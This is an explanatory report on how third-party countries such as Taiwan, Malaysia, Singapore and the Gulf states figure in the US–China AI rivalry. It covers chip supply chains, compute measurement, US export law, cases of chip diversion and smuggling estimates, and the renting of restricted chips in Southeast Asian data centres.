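# Third-party countries in the AI rivalry: how chips, money, technology and influence pass through them, and how they choose sides

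## Who leads in AI, who does not, and why the countries in between matter

Third-party countries are states other than the United States and China that supply, finance, host or use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are the leading powers because their firms train nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. The two compete to build the best systems and to get other countries to use them. Third-party countries have a part in both contests. Taiwan manufactures the chips, the Gulf states offer money and sites, chips reach Chinese buyers through Malaysia, and most governments have to decide whose technology to buy.

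*AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (GZERO Media, 2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these two "producer states" and all others "dependent states", dependent to varying degrees. The differences are large, and the two producer states also depend on a few of the others.

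### The AI stack, layer by layer

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI depends on: energy, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications.

Any country with spare generating capacity can offer to host data centres. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The Gulf states combine cheap energy with capital to invest, but their location exposes them to disruption in the Strait of Hormuz. In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, judged on its page *Geopolitics of AI* that a prolonged crisis there could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the wider buildout.

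Third-party countries have more control over chips than over any other layer of AI. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, but all three rely on other companies to make them. In Epoch AI's data on chip components, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplies both the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins processor to memory. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory inside the package. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

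China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that Huawei imported processor dies from TSMC, as well as memory, for its chips until export controls tightened. China is stronger further up the supply chain. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies about 90% of the rare earths needed for semiconductors and more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials.

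The United States has a wide lead in data centres and cloud services. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the Stanford AI Index as reported by MeriTalk. Many data centres hold no AI chips, however, so chip ownership is a better guide to AI capacity than the number of buildings. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta are major cloud companies, which rent out part of that capacity over a network.

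The United States and China are closest in the performance of their models. The top American model was only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026, according to the same Stanford report. The gap is much larger on some harder tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment, from July 2026, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is open-weight, which means that its developer publishes its trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run it. The assessors asked models to exploit 41 recent software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of them, while the best closed models averaged twenty. The assessors had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap.

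Most countries encounter AI at the last layer, applications, which is also a major focus of Chinese policy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that China pursues a "full-stack approach", from chips to applications, and that its policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful tool rather than to achieve artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026).

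Many governments want to control more of the AI stack themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counts government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Forty per cent of those countries have only one project. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing power, models and data. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index that accompanies CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* concludes that building a national data centre moves a country's dependence from one American layer to another, from cloud companies to chip suppliers.

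The six layers are a simplification. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and records which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. For every country, it lists separately the elements that its companies supply and the activities on its soil. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of those elements has production or operations on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of semiconductors. The distinction matters for bargaining because a host government can inspect a plant, tax it or refuse it a permit, but a foreign owner decides whether to move it elsewhere. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link amounts to government control.

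### Measuring computing power

Compute is the capacity to do the calculations that train and run AI models, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. Chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading, and two other measures are now in general use.

US export rules rely on total processing performance, or TPP. It equals the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

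1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or a TPP of about 15,800.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Under US rules issued in October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require an exporter applying for a licence to add up the TPP of every chip in each item, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,700.

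Researchers compare the computing power of countries or companies in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the performance of a given stock of chips. You et al. base the conversion on each chip's highest rated speed for operations of 8 bits or more. They assume that Huawei produced about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and that each performs 1,500 to 1,600 trillion such operations per second, a little under four-fifths of an H100's speed. On those assumptions, the year's production equals about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

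Both measures use rated speed, but a chip in use also spends time moving data to and from memory and other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, which suggests how much this can matter. The H100-equivalent is good enough for measuring shares of the world total, but two countries with equal totals may get different amounts of work from their chips.

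### How concentrated compute is

The most widely quoted figure comes from CNAS's Sovereign AI Index of April 2026, which puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. The index cites an Epoch AI analysis of June 2025, which draws on a dataset of large computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes the dataset, reports that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, but considers the split between countries broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working with Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese entries as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. The 90% figure is therefore a reasonable indication of scale, but it is old and comes from a partial sample.

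Epoch AI made a newer estimate in October 2026 from customs records, which give a fair idea of where advanced AI chips go because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. It estimated that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, nearly twice what the CNAS figure implies. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%, and China's share of the world's AI chips by number as about 18%. China's share of compute is much lower because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips.

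An American company may keep its chips in Malaysia or Norway, so counting chips by owner is different from counting them by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts the world's chips by owner at the end of 2025. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are large omissions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at that time at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's recorded share comes to a little over a million. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings the Chinese share to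 between 8% and 9%. Much of China's stock of chips may therefore have come through other countries in violation of American law.

These shares will soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates on its chip page that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped Google chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, equal to a tenth of all the capacity the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The estimates of these shares differ for China and the rest of the world, but all of them put the United States far ahead.

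### How US export law applies outside the United States

American law can govern the sale of a chip between two foreign companies even if the chip has never been in the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, apply to American goods wherever they are, so a trader in Malaysia who resells an American server to China may need an American licence. They also apply to many goods made in other countries. Under the Bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an advanced chip from a foreign plant comes under US jurisdiction if the chip, or essential equipment in the plant, including testing equipment, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC's AI chips meet this condition because chipmakers everywhere use American design software and tools. The rule for advanced chips also requires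 that the seller know where the chip is going. It applies if the destination is one of a list of countries, which includes China and several Gulf states, or if the buyer is a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers sales to a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary, although Malaysia is not on the list. Whether a particular sale then needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user.

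The regulations were written for goods that change hands, and a customer who uses chips over a network receives no goods. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy, until a US rule of November 2026 required a licence for large rentals of this kind.

### Conduits, dependence and the sense in which the order is multipolar

A conduit is a country through which goods, money, technology or influence pass from one state to another, with or without its government's intent. Malaysia is an example. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling. The figures do not imply that the Malaysian government wanted the trade.

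In this report, a country depends on another for something when losing it would be harmful and replacing it would be slow or expensive. A country has influence when it can get another government to do something that government would not otherwise do. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its makers into use elsewhere. It can happen without giving the maker much influence. For example, if a ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the maker cannot cut off its access to the model. The US government has sought to regulate diffusion, most openly in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and models.

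Two states have nearly everything at the frontier of AI, although many diplomats and scholars describe the present international order as multipolar. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which set the usual way of counting poles, identifies them by the overall capabilities of states. Applied to frontier AI alone, this method gives two poles at most, and arguably only one, given the sevenfold American lead in compute. The term "multipolar" better describes the supply and adoption of AI. Essential machines, memory, materials, energy and capital are spread among many suppliers, and Liu and Turobov find that most European countries hold several positions in the supply chain, while Japan holds a few in each of many layers. Governments can also choose whose technology to adopt. The order is multipolar in that several states can delay, redirect or hinder what the leading powers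 want to do, though no third state could soon replace either of them.

### Exposure and leverage in a middle position

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade becomes a source of political power. Both countries gain from trade and either can stop it, so the one that would suffer less from a stoppage has an advantage over the other. His example was Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, yet Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade. Germany could have managed without Bulgarian goods with little difficulty, while Bulgaria had no other buyer of that size. Merchants and farmers who depended on the German market therefore had strong reason to urge their government to keep Germany content.

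A country that runs its public services on one foreign cloud provider is in a position similar to Bulgaria's. Hirschman's reasoning also explains the opposite case, in which larger economies depend on a small country. Dependence comes from the difficulty of finding a substitute, and the value of the trade can be a poor guide to that. ASML's sales are small beside the revenues of the companies that rely on its machines, but no other company sells such machines, so the Netherlands matters in this industry far more than its size would suggest.

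Hirschman dealt with pairs of countries. "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is about networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what goes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under European law and strong American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran lost much of its ability to receive payment for oil.

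The hub in that case, SWIFT, was in Belgium, a third-party country, but Belgium was not free to use it as it liked. In Farrell and Newman's account, a state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and institutions able to use it, and the United States could also put pressure on SWIFT and the banks behind it. Taiwan has the same difficulty with TSMC's factories. They are a chokepoint on Taiwanese soil, but because they use American technology, the United States can also restrict by law who gets their chips. Using a chokepoint also has a drawback for the user, since those who have been cut off, or fear they will be, look for other suppliers.

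In *Structural Holes* (1992), the sociologist Ronald Burt argued that an intermediary who links two groups with no other connection benefits from hearing early what each group knows and from having a say in the terms on which they deal. Burt later tested the idea on several hundred managers who ran supply chains at a large American electronics company. Those whose contacts reached across otherwise separate groups tended to earn more, and senior executives rated their ideas more highly.

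Export controls open up gaps of this kind between states. An American chip seller and a Chinese AI company would gladly deal with each other directly. When the law stops them, a data-centre owner in a third country can profit by buying chips from the seller and renting computing power to the AI company. The host country gains investment and perhaps the attention of both governments. Burt's theory implies that this advantage shrinks if the two sides find a way to deal directly, or if a neighbouring country offers the same service for less. Countries also face a danger that few of Burt's managers did, because the United States, one of the two sides they connect, writes the rules for the trade and can require the intermediary to have a licence too.

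## Chips resold through third countries

Some of the trade through intermediaries between American chip sellers and Chinese buyers is illegal. Diversion means sending a controlled item on to a buyer or place that its export terms do not allow. With AI chips, this usually means a company in a third country buys servers and someone then sends them on to China without an American licence.

### How a chip gets from its maker to a buyer in China

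Nvidia sells many of its AI processors to companies that build them into servers, such as Supermicro of San Jose, California. The server maker sells the finished servers, directly or through a distributor, to a company in a country such as Malaysia, on the understanding that the buyer will use them there. This sale may be lawful, although WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that since November 2026 Washington has also required licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The offence occurs when the buyer, or a broker working with it, ships the servers to China. Sellers in China can advertise openly because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under American export controls.

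Few of the parties see the whole route:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which assemblers buy its processors, and some large installations | Where each server is a year later |
| Assembler or distributor | The buyer's name, order and delivery address | Whether the buyer is acting for someone else |
| Buyer in the third country | The purchase, and the onward shipment if it arranges one | The final user, if a broker stands in between |
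| Freight company | Boxes and paperwork | The contents of sealed boxes |
| Customs service | The declaration, and the few shipments its officers open | Everything in the other shipments |
| US investigators | Licence applications and American companies' sales records | The inside of a foreign data centre, unless the host government cooperates |

Most checks on servers happen only once, so they can't show whether the machines are moved later. An export licence also covers only a particular shipment and depends on the recipient to keep its promises afterwards. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* describes Chinese financing records that list a rack of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips as collateral for a $14 million loan in Shanghai. The Taiwanese assembler Gigabyte says it sent racks to Malaysia under licence. If the Shanghai rack was one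 of them, the licence did not keep it in Malaysia.

Small quantities are even harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months as part of much larger contracts for other equipment. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are a minimum.

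### What defendants have admitted and what prosecutors allege

In December 2025 US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that had moved or tried to move more than $160 million of Nvidia chips. A Houston company and its owner had already pleaded guilty, according to Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025). Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that two other men were in custody, accused of conspiracy, and that the Justice Department said it had seized over $50 million of chips.

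A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with exporting chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025. They allege that the group set up a shell company to buy the chips and sent them through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Good Morning America's *3 Chinese nationals charged with smuggling Nvidia, HP chips to China* (2025).

The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. One of the three was still a fugitive when the charges became public, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the men worked with brokers and customers in China to place orders through an unnamed company in Southeast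 Asia. According to the allegations reported by CFO Dive, the manufacturer sent servers assembled in the United States to its facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

Most reports of the case cite $2.5 billion, which is the value of the servers sold to the Southeast Asian company in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors state explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of what the company ordered went there. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report that Supermicro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators. Liaw left Supermicro's board after the indictment. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) noted in April that prosecutors had not yet proved the allegations.

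### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is under investigation in two countries, and neither has announced charges against it. The company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). This made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

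The suspicion that Megaspeed's processors went to China rests largely on a gap of about 50,000 between two counts. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The rest may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that the inventory missed.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company together and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In October 2025 the US senator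 Tom Cotton called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" in a letter to the Commerce secretary (Cotton, 2025). On 23 November 2026 Commerce added the company to its Entity List, the trade blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

The listing covers seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six are Megaspeed, its parent and its subsidiaries. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the Malaysian subsidiaries. The firms now need a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce justified the listing by a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred. The joint statement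 likewise refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Some news reports make stronger claims than the published documents.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its processors, which could settle the question of the missing 50,000 if the results become public.

AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the blacklisting that investigators there were looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws. They had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they found "no basis for further prosecution". That finding does not clear the company under American law, which covers different conduct.

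### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It first listed chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing outside China, which came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for about 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed gap for 111,000. Together they make up nearly nine-tenths of the total, and no court has decided either case. A plea deal supports the count for the Houston company, which contributes 1,776.

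Epoch AI then reduced the total because allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived. For example, it assumed that Megaspeed diverted anywhere between none and all of the missing 50,000. Next, it raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption was that about a quarter of diverted chips had been detected, which is similar to estimated detection rates for tax evasion.

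Because the inputs are so uncertain, Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the result and repeats the process many times to build up a distribution. A rough calculation with middle values shows the logic. Take three-quarters of the Supermicro figure (106,000), half of the Megaspeed figure (55,000) and all the smaller cases (30,000). Assume that reports are 80% accurate and that a quarter of diversion has come to light:

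(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents.

The simulation's median for this approach was 530,000. The rough calculation would give 1.5 million if only 10% of diversion had been detected, and 190,000 if 80% had. Those results nearly match the simulation's range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate, which has the least direct evidence of any input, causes most of the uncertainty. Megaspeed affects the estimate less than its share of the list suggests. If it had diverted nothing, the rough calculation would still give about 435,000.

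The second approach starts from the market inside China. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found 70 to 100 sellers of restricted chips in 2024, with orders ranging from a few dozen chips to 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gave a median estimate of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

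The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent. Several brokers appear on both lists, and some servers that reporters saw for sale in China may be the ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro. Epoch AI combined the approaches by averaging their random draws, which narrows the final range, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

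Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude, partly because they share methods. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called these data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS work to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also drew on CNAS for its model of the resale market.

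Smuggled chips would make up about a third of all the AI compute in China by Epoch AI's median estimate, with a range from a little under a fifth to a majority. Epoch AI also estimates that the number of chips smuggled rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because about half of the 2025 chips were the more powerful Blackwells.

### What the customs records of Malaysia and China show

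Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on indictments or news reports. A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear as an export in Malaysia's records and an import in China's. In September 2026, Juniewicz, who also wrote the April estimate, reported that China's recorded server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 exceeded Malaysia's recorded server exports to China by $3.2 billion.

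Gaps of this kind are common, and many have innocent causes:

- Countries usually value exports at the port of departure, and imports with freight and insurance included. The World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* uses these two bases for the country's totals. Even if transport added a tenth, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise to less than $0.7 billion.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Over two years this makes little difference.
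- The customs heading for computers covers everything from laptops to AI servers, and the two services may put the same machine under different subheadings.
- Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going as far as they know. A server that a factory in Malaysia assembles and sells through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia, and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong.
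- Cargo that only changes planes, or stays in a free-trade zone, may never enter the export statistics.

Valuation and timing are far too small to explain the gap. Indirect routes and differences in classification could explain much more of it, and the totals alone cannot rule them out. The direction of the gap, however, supports smuggling as an explanation. A smuggler has a reason to mislead Malaysian customs but little reason to mislead Chinese customs, since importing the servers breaks no Chinese rule on chips. Smuggling should therefore make Malaysia's figure too low and leave China's roughly right.

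Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport fit this pattern. In June 2026 Malaysian customs found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about US$13 million, in cargo declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they found another 30, worth about $12 million, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A server misdeclared on export but correctly declared on entering China produces the kind of gap that Juniewicz found.

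The trade data and the April estimate are compatible. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese importers declared black-market prices, which are one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, the same sum would buy between 90,000 and 120,000. The Malaysian route would account for between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's median, and most of the trade would have taken other routes or moved in shipments that neither country recorded as servers.

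### What legal sales of the H200 change

Since January 2026, American rules have allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China with government approval. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is far above the performance threshold at which exports require a licence. In principle, a Chinese company that can buy one legally has no reason to pay a smuggler's premium or go without Nvidia's warranty and support.

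Legal supply was slow to start. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was starting up production for Chinese customers, according to a caption in Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). Sales also need Beijing's permission as well as Washington's. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand on the black market appeared to fall. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

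Even a plentiful supply of legal H200s would compete with only part of the smuggling trade, because Blackwell chips remain off limits. Epoch AI counts each B200 as about two and a half H100s. If half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the older chips that an H200 could replace made up less than a third of the smuggled computing power. Some Blackwell buyers would settle for a larger number of legal H200s, but those who want the best hardware would still need a smuggler.

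### Whether host governments are willing, negligent or unable to see

None of these indictments or official findings accuses a Singaporean or Malaysian official of taking part. Singapore's police joined the American inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, and Malaysia has seized servers and publicised the seizures. But these steps demanded little of either government, and both have a motive not to investigate too closely, because they want the data centres that legitimate chip imports make possible. The evidence is enough to reject the idea of open collusion, but it cannot show how hard either government tried to stop the resales.

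Malaysia's earlier failure to stop chips from being resold to China was in good part due to inability. It began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips only in 2025, under US pressure. Before then, customs officers had little ground to stop a correctly declared server on its way to China. In March 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the US wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", as Fortune (2025) reported. The volumes made this a large task. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia that month, more than four times as much as a year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

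It is a weaker excuse for what has happened since. Juniewicz's comparison uses trade statistics, not secret intelligence, and the Malaysian government could have made it first. The two seizures of 2026 add up to about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap in the 2024–25 records. The permit rule may have driven much of the trade elsewhere, leaving less to seize, or customs may still be missing most of it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because officials declined to disclose where the October shipment came from or where it was going, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). Officials have alleged a false declaration and a missing permit.

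The American record gives some reason to be cautious about calling this negligence. *TIMELINE*, by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, accuses the Commerce Department of mishandling the Megaspeed case, while the department points to seventeen defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. American investigators had more legal power over the chips than either host government and could demand sales records from Nvidia. They still opened a file on Megaspeed at some point in 2024 and took more than two years to blacklist it, in November 2026.

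## Renting restricted chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them over the internet, which is called remote access. For example, a data centre operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and keeps them there, as the export terms require. The Chinese company, which could not legally have bought the chips, sends its code and training data to the servers and downloads the finished model.

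Remote access was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count it as an "export". The Bureau advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It could still have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to chip exports, as *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out, but it did not use that power.

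Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they mostly prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil.

The known deals differ greatly in size. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train financial and scientific systems. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. If a B200 equals two and a half H100s, Tencent's deal is equivalent to 37,500 H100s and INF Tech's to fewer than 6,000. ByteDance and Alibaba are probably the largest users. TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that both train their latest language models in foreign-owned data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

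### Who owns, finances and uses the machines

Renting out a chip usually involves several companies. One owns the building and its power supply, and another buys and installs the servers. In Asia the second is often a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Banks lend to both, and the customer signs a contract that may run for five to seven years. In the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, YTL owned a data centre, Speedmatrix operated the Nvidia chips in it, and Alibaba was the customer, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Speedmatrix and Megaspeed are both now on the US blacklist.

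Data centres in Southeast Asia are more likely than those in the United States to be used by companies that don't own them. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that companies built 48% of live American capacity for themselves, but only 16% of Southeast Asia's data centres. The other 84% is colocation, in which an owner rents space and power to other companies. Garcia Herrero links 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China through known owners and tenants. That share would rise to 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is very unlikely.

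The nationality of a data centre's owner is a poor guide to who uses its chips. Bridge Data Centres belongs to the American investment firm Bain, but its business with ByteDance ties it closely to China. Bridge and DayOne, another operator in the same position, together hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators in the region. Chinese companies also run their own sites, and Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

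Much of the money comes from banks in the region. Syndicated loans, which several banks share, have raised $48 billion for Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. Southeast Asian banks supplied 31% of that, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Only $3.6 billion went to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese customers, though Garcia Herrero warns that the data are scarce. Chinese banks may have provided much more by lending to the companies that use the data centres. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion towards a single loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia.

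### What Malaysia gains and what it pays

Malaysia has bet more on this business than any of its neighbours. It approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). That was 35.2% of all the investment it approved. By comparison, CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, put the whole Southeast Asian market for computing-centre services at $8.7 billion in 2025.

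Approved investment overstates the benefit to Malaysia. Some projects never go ahead, and a large part of the cost of an AI data centre is imported servers, so that money goes to Nvidia and its suppliers. Malaysia gets the construction work, land and electricity sales, the wages of site staff, and whatever tax the operators pay after incentives. Data centres need many workers during construction and few afterwards. Workers can use their skills elsewhere, but some jobs depend on Chinese demand. Mustaffa interviewed a project manager who had left a China-linked computing firm in Johor in October and who thought, after the American rule came out, that they might have to change industry.

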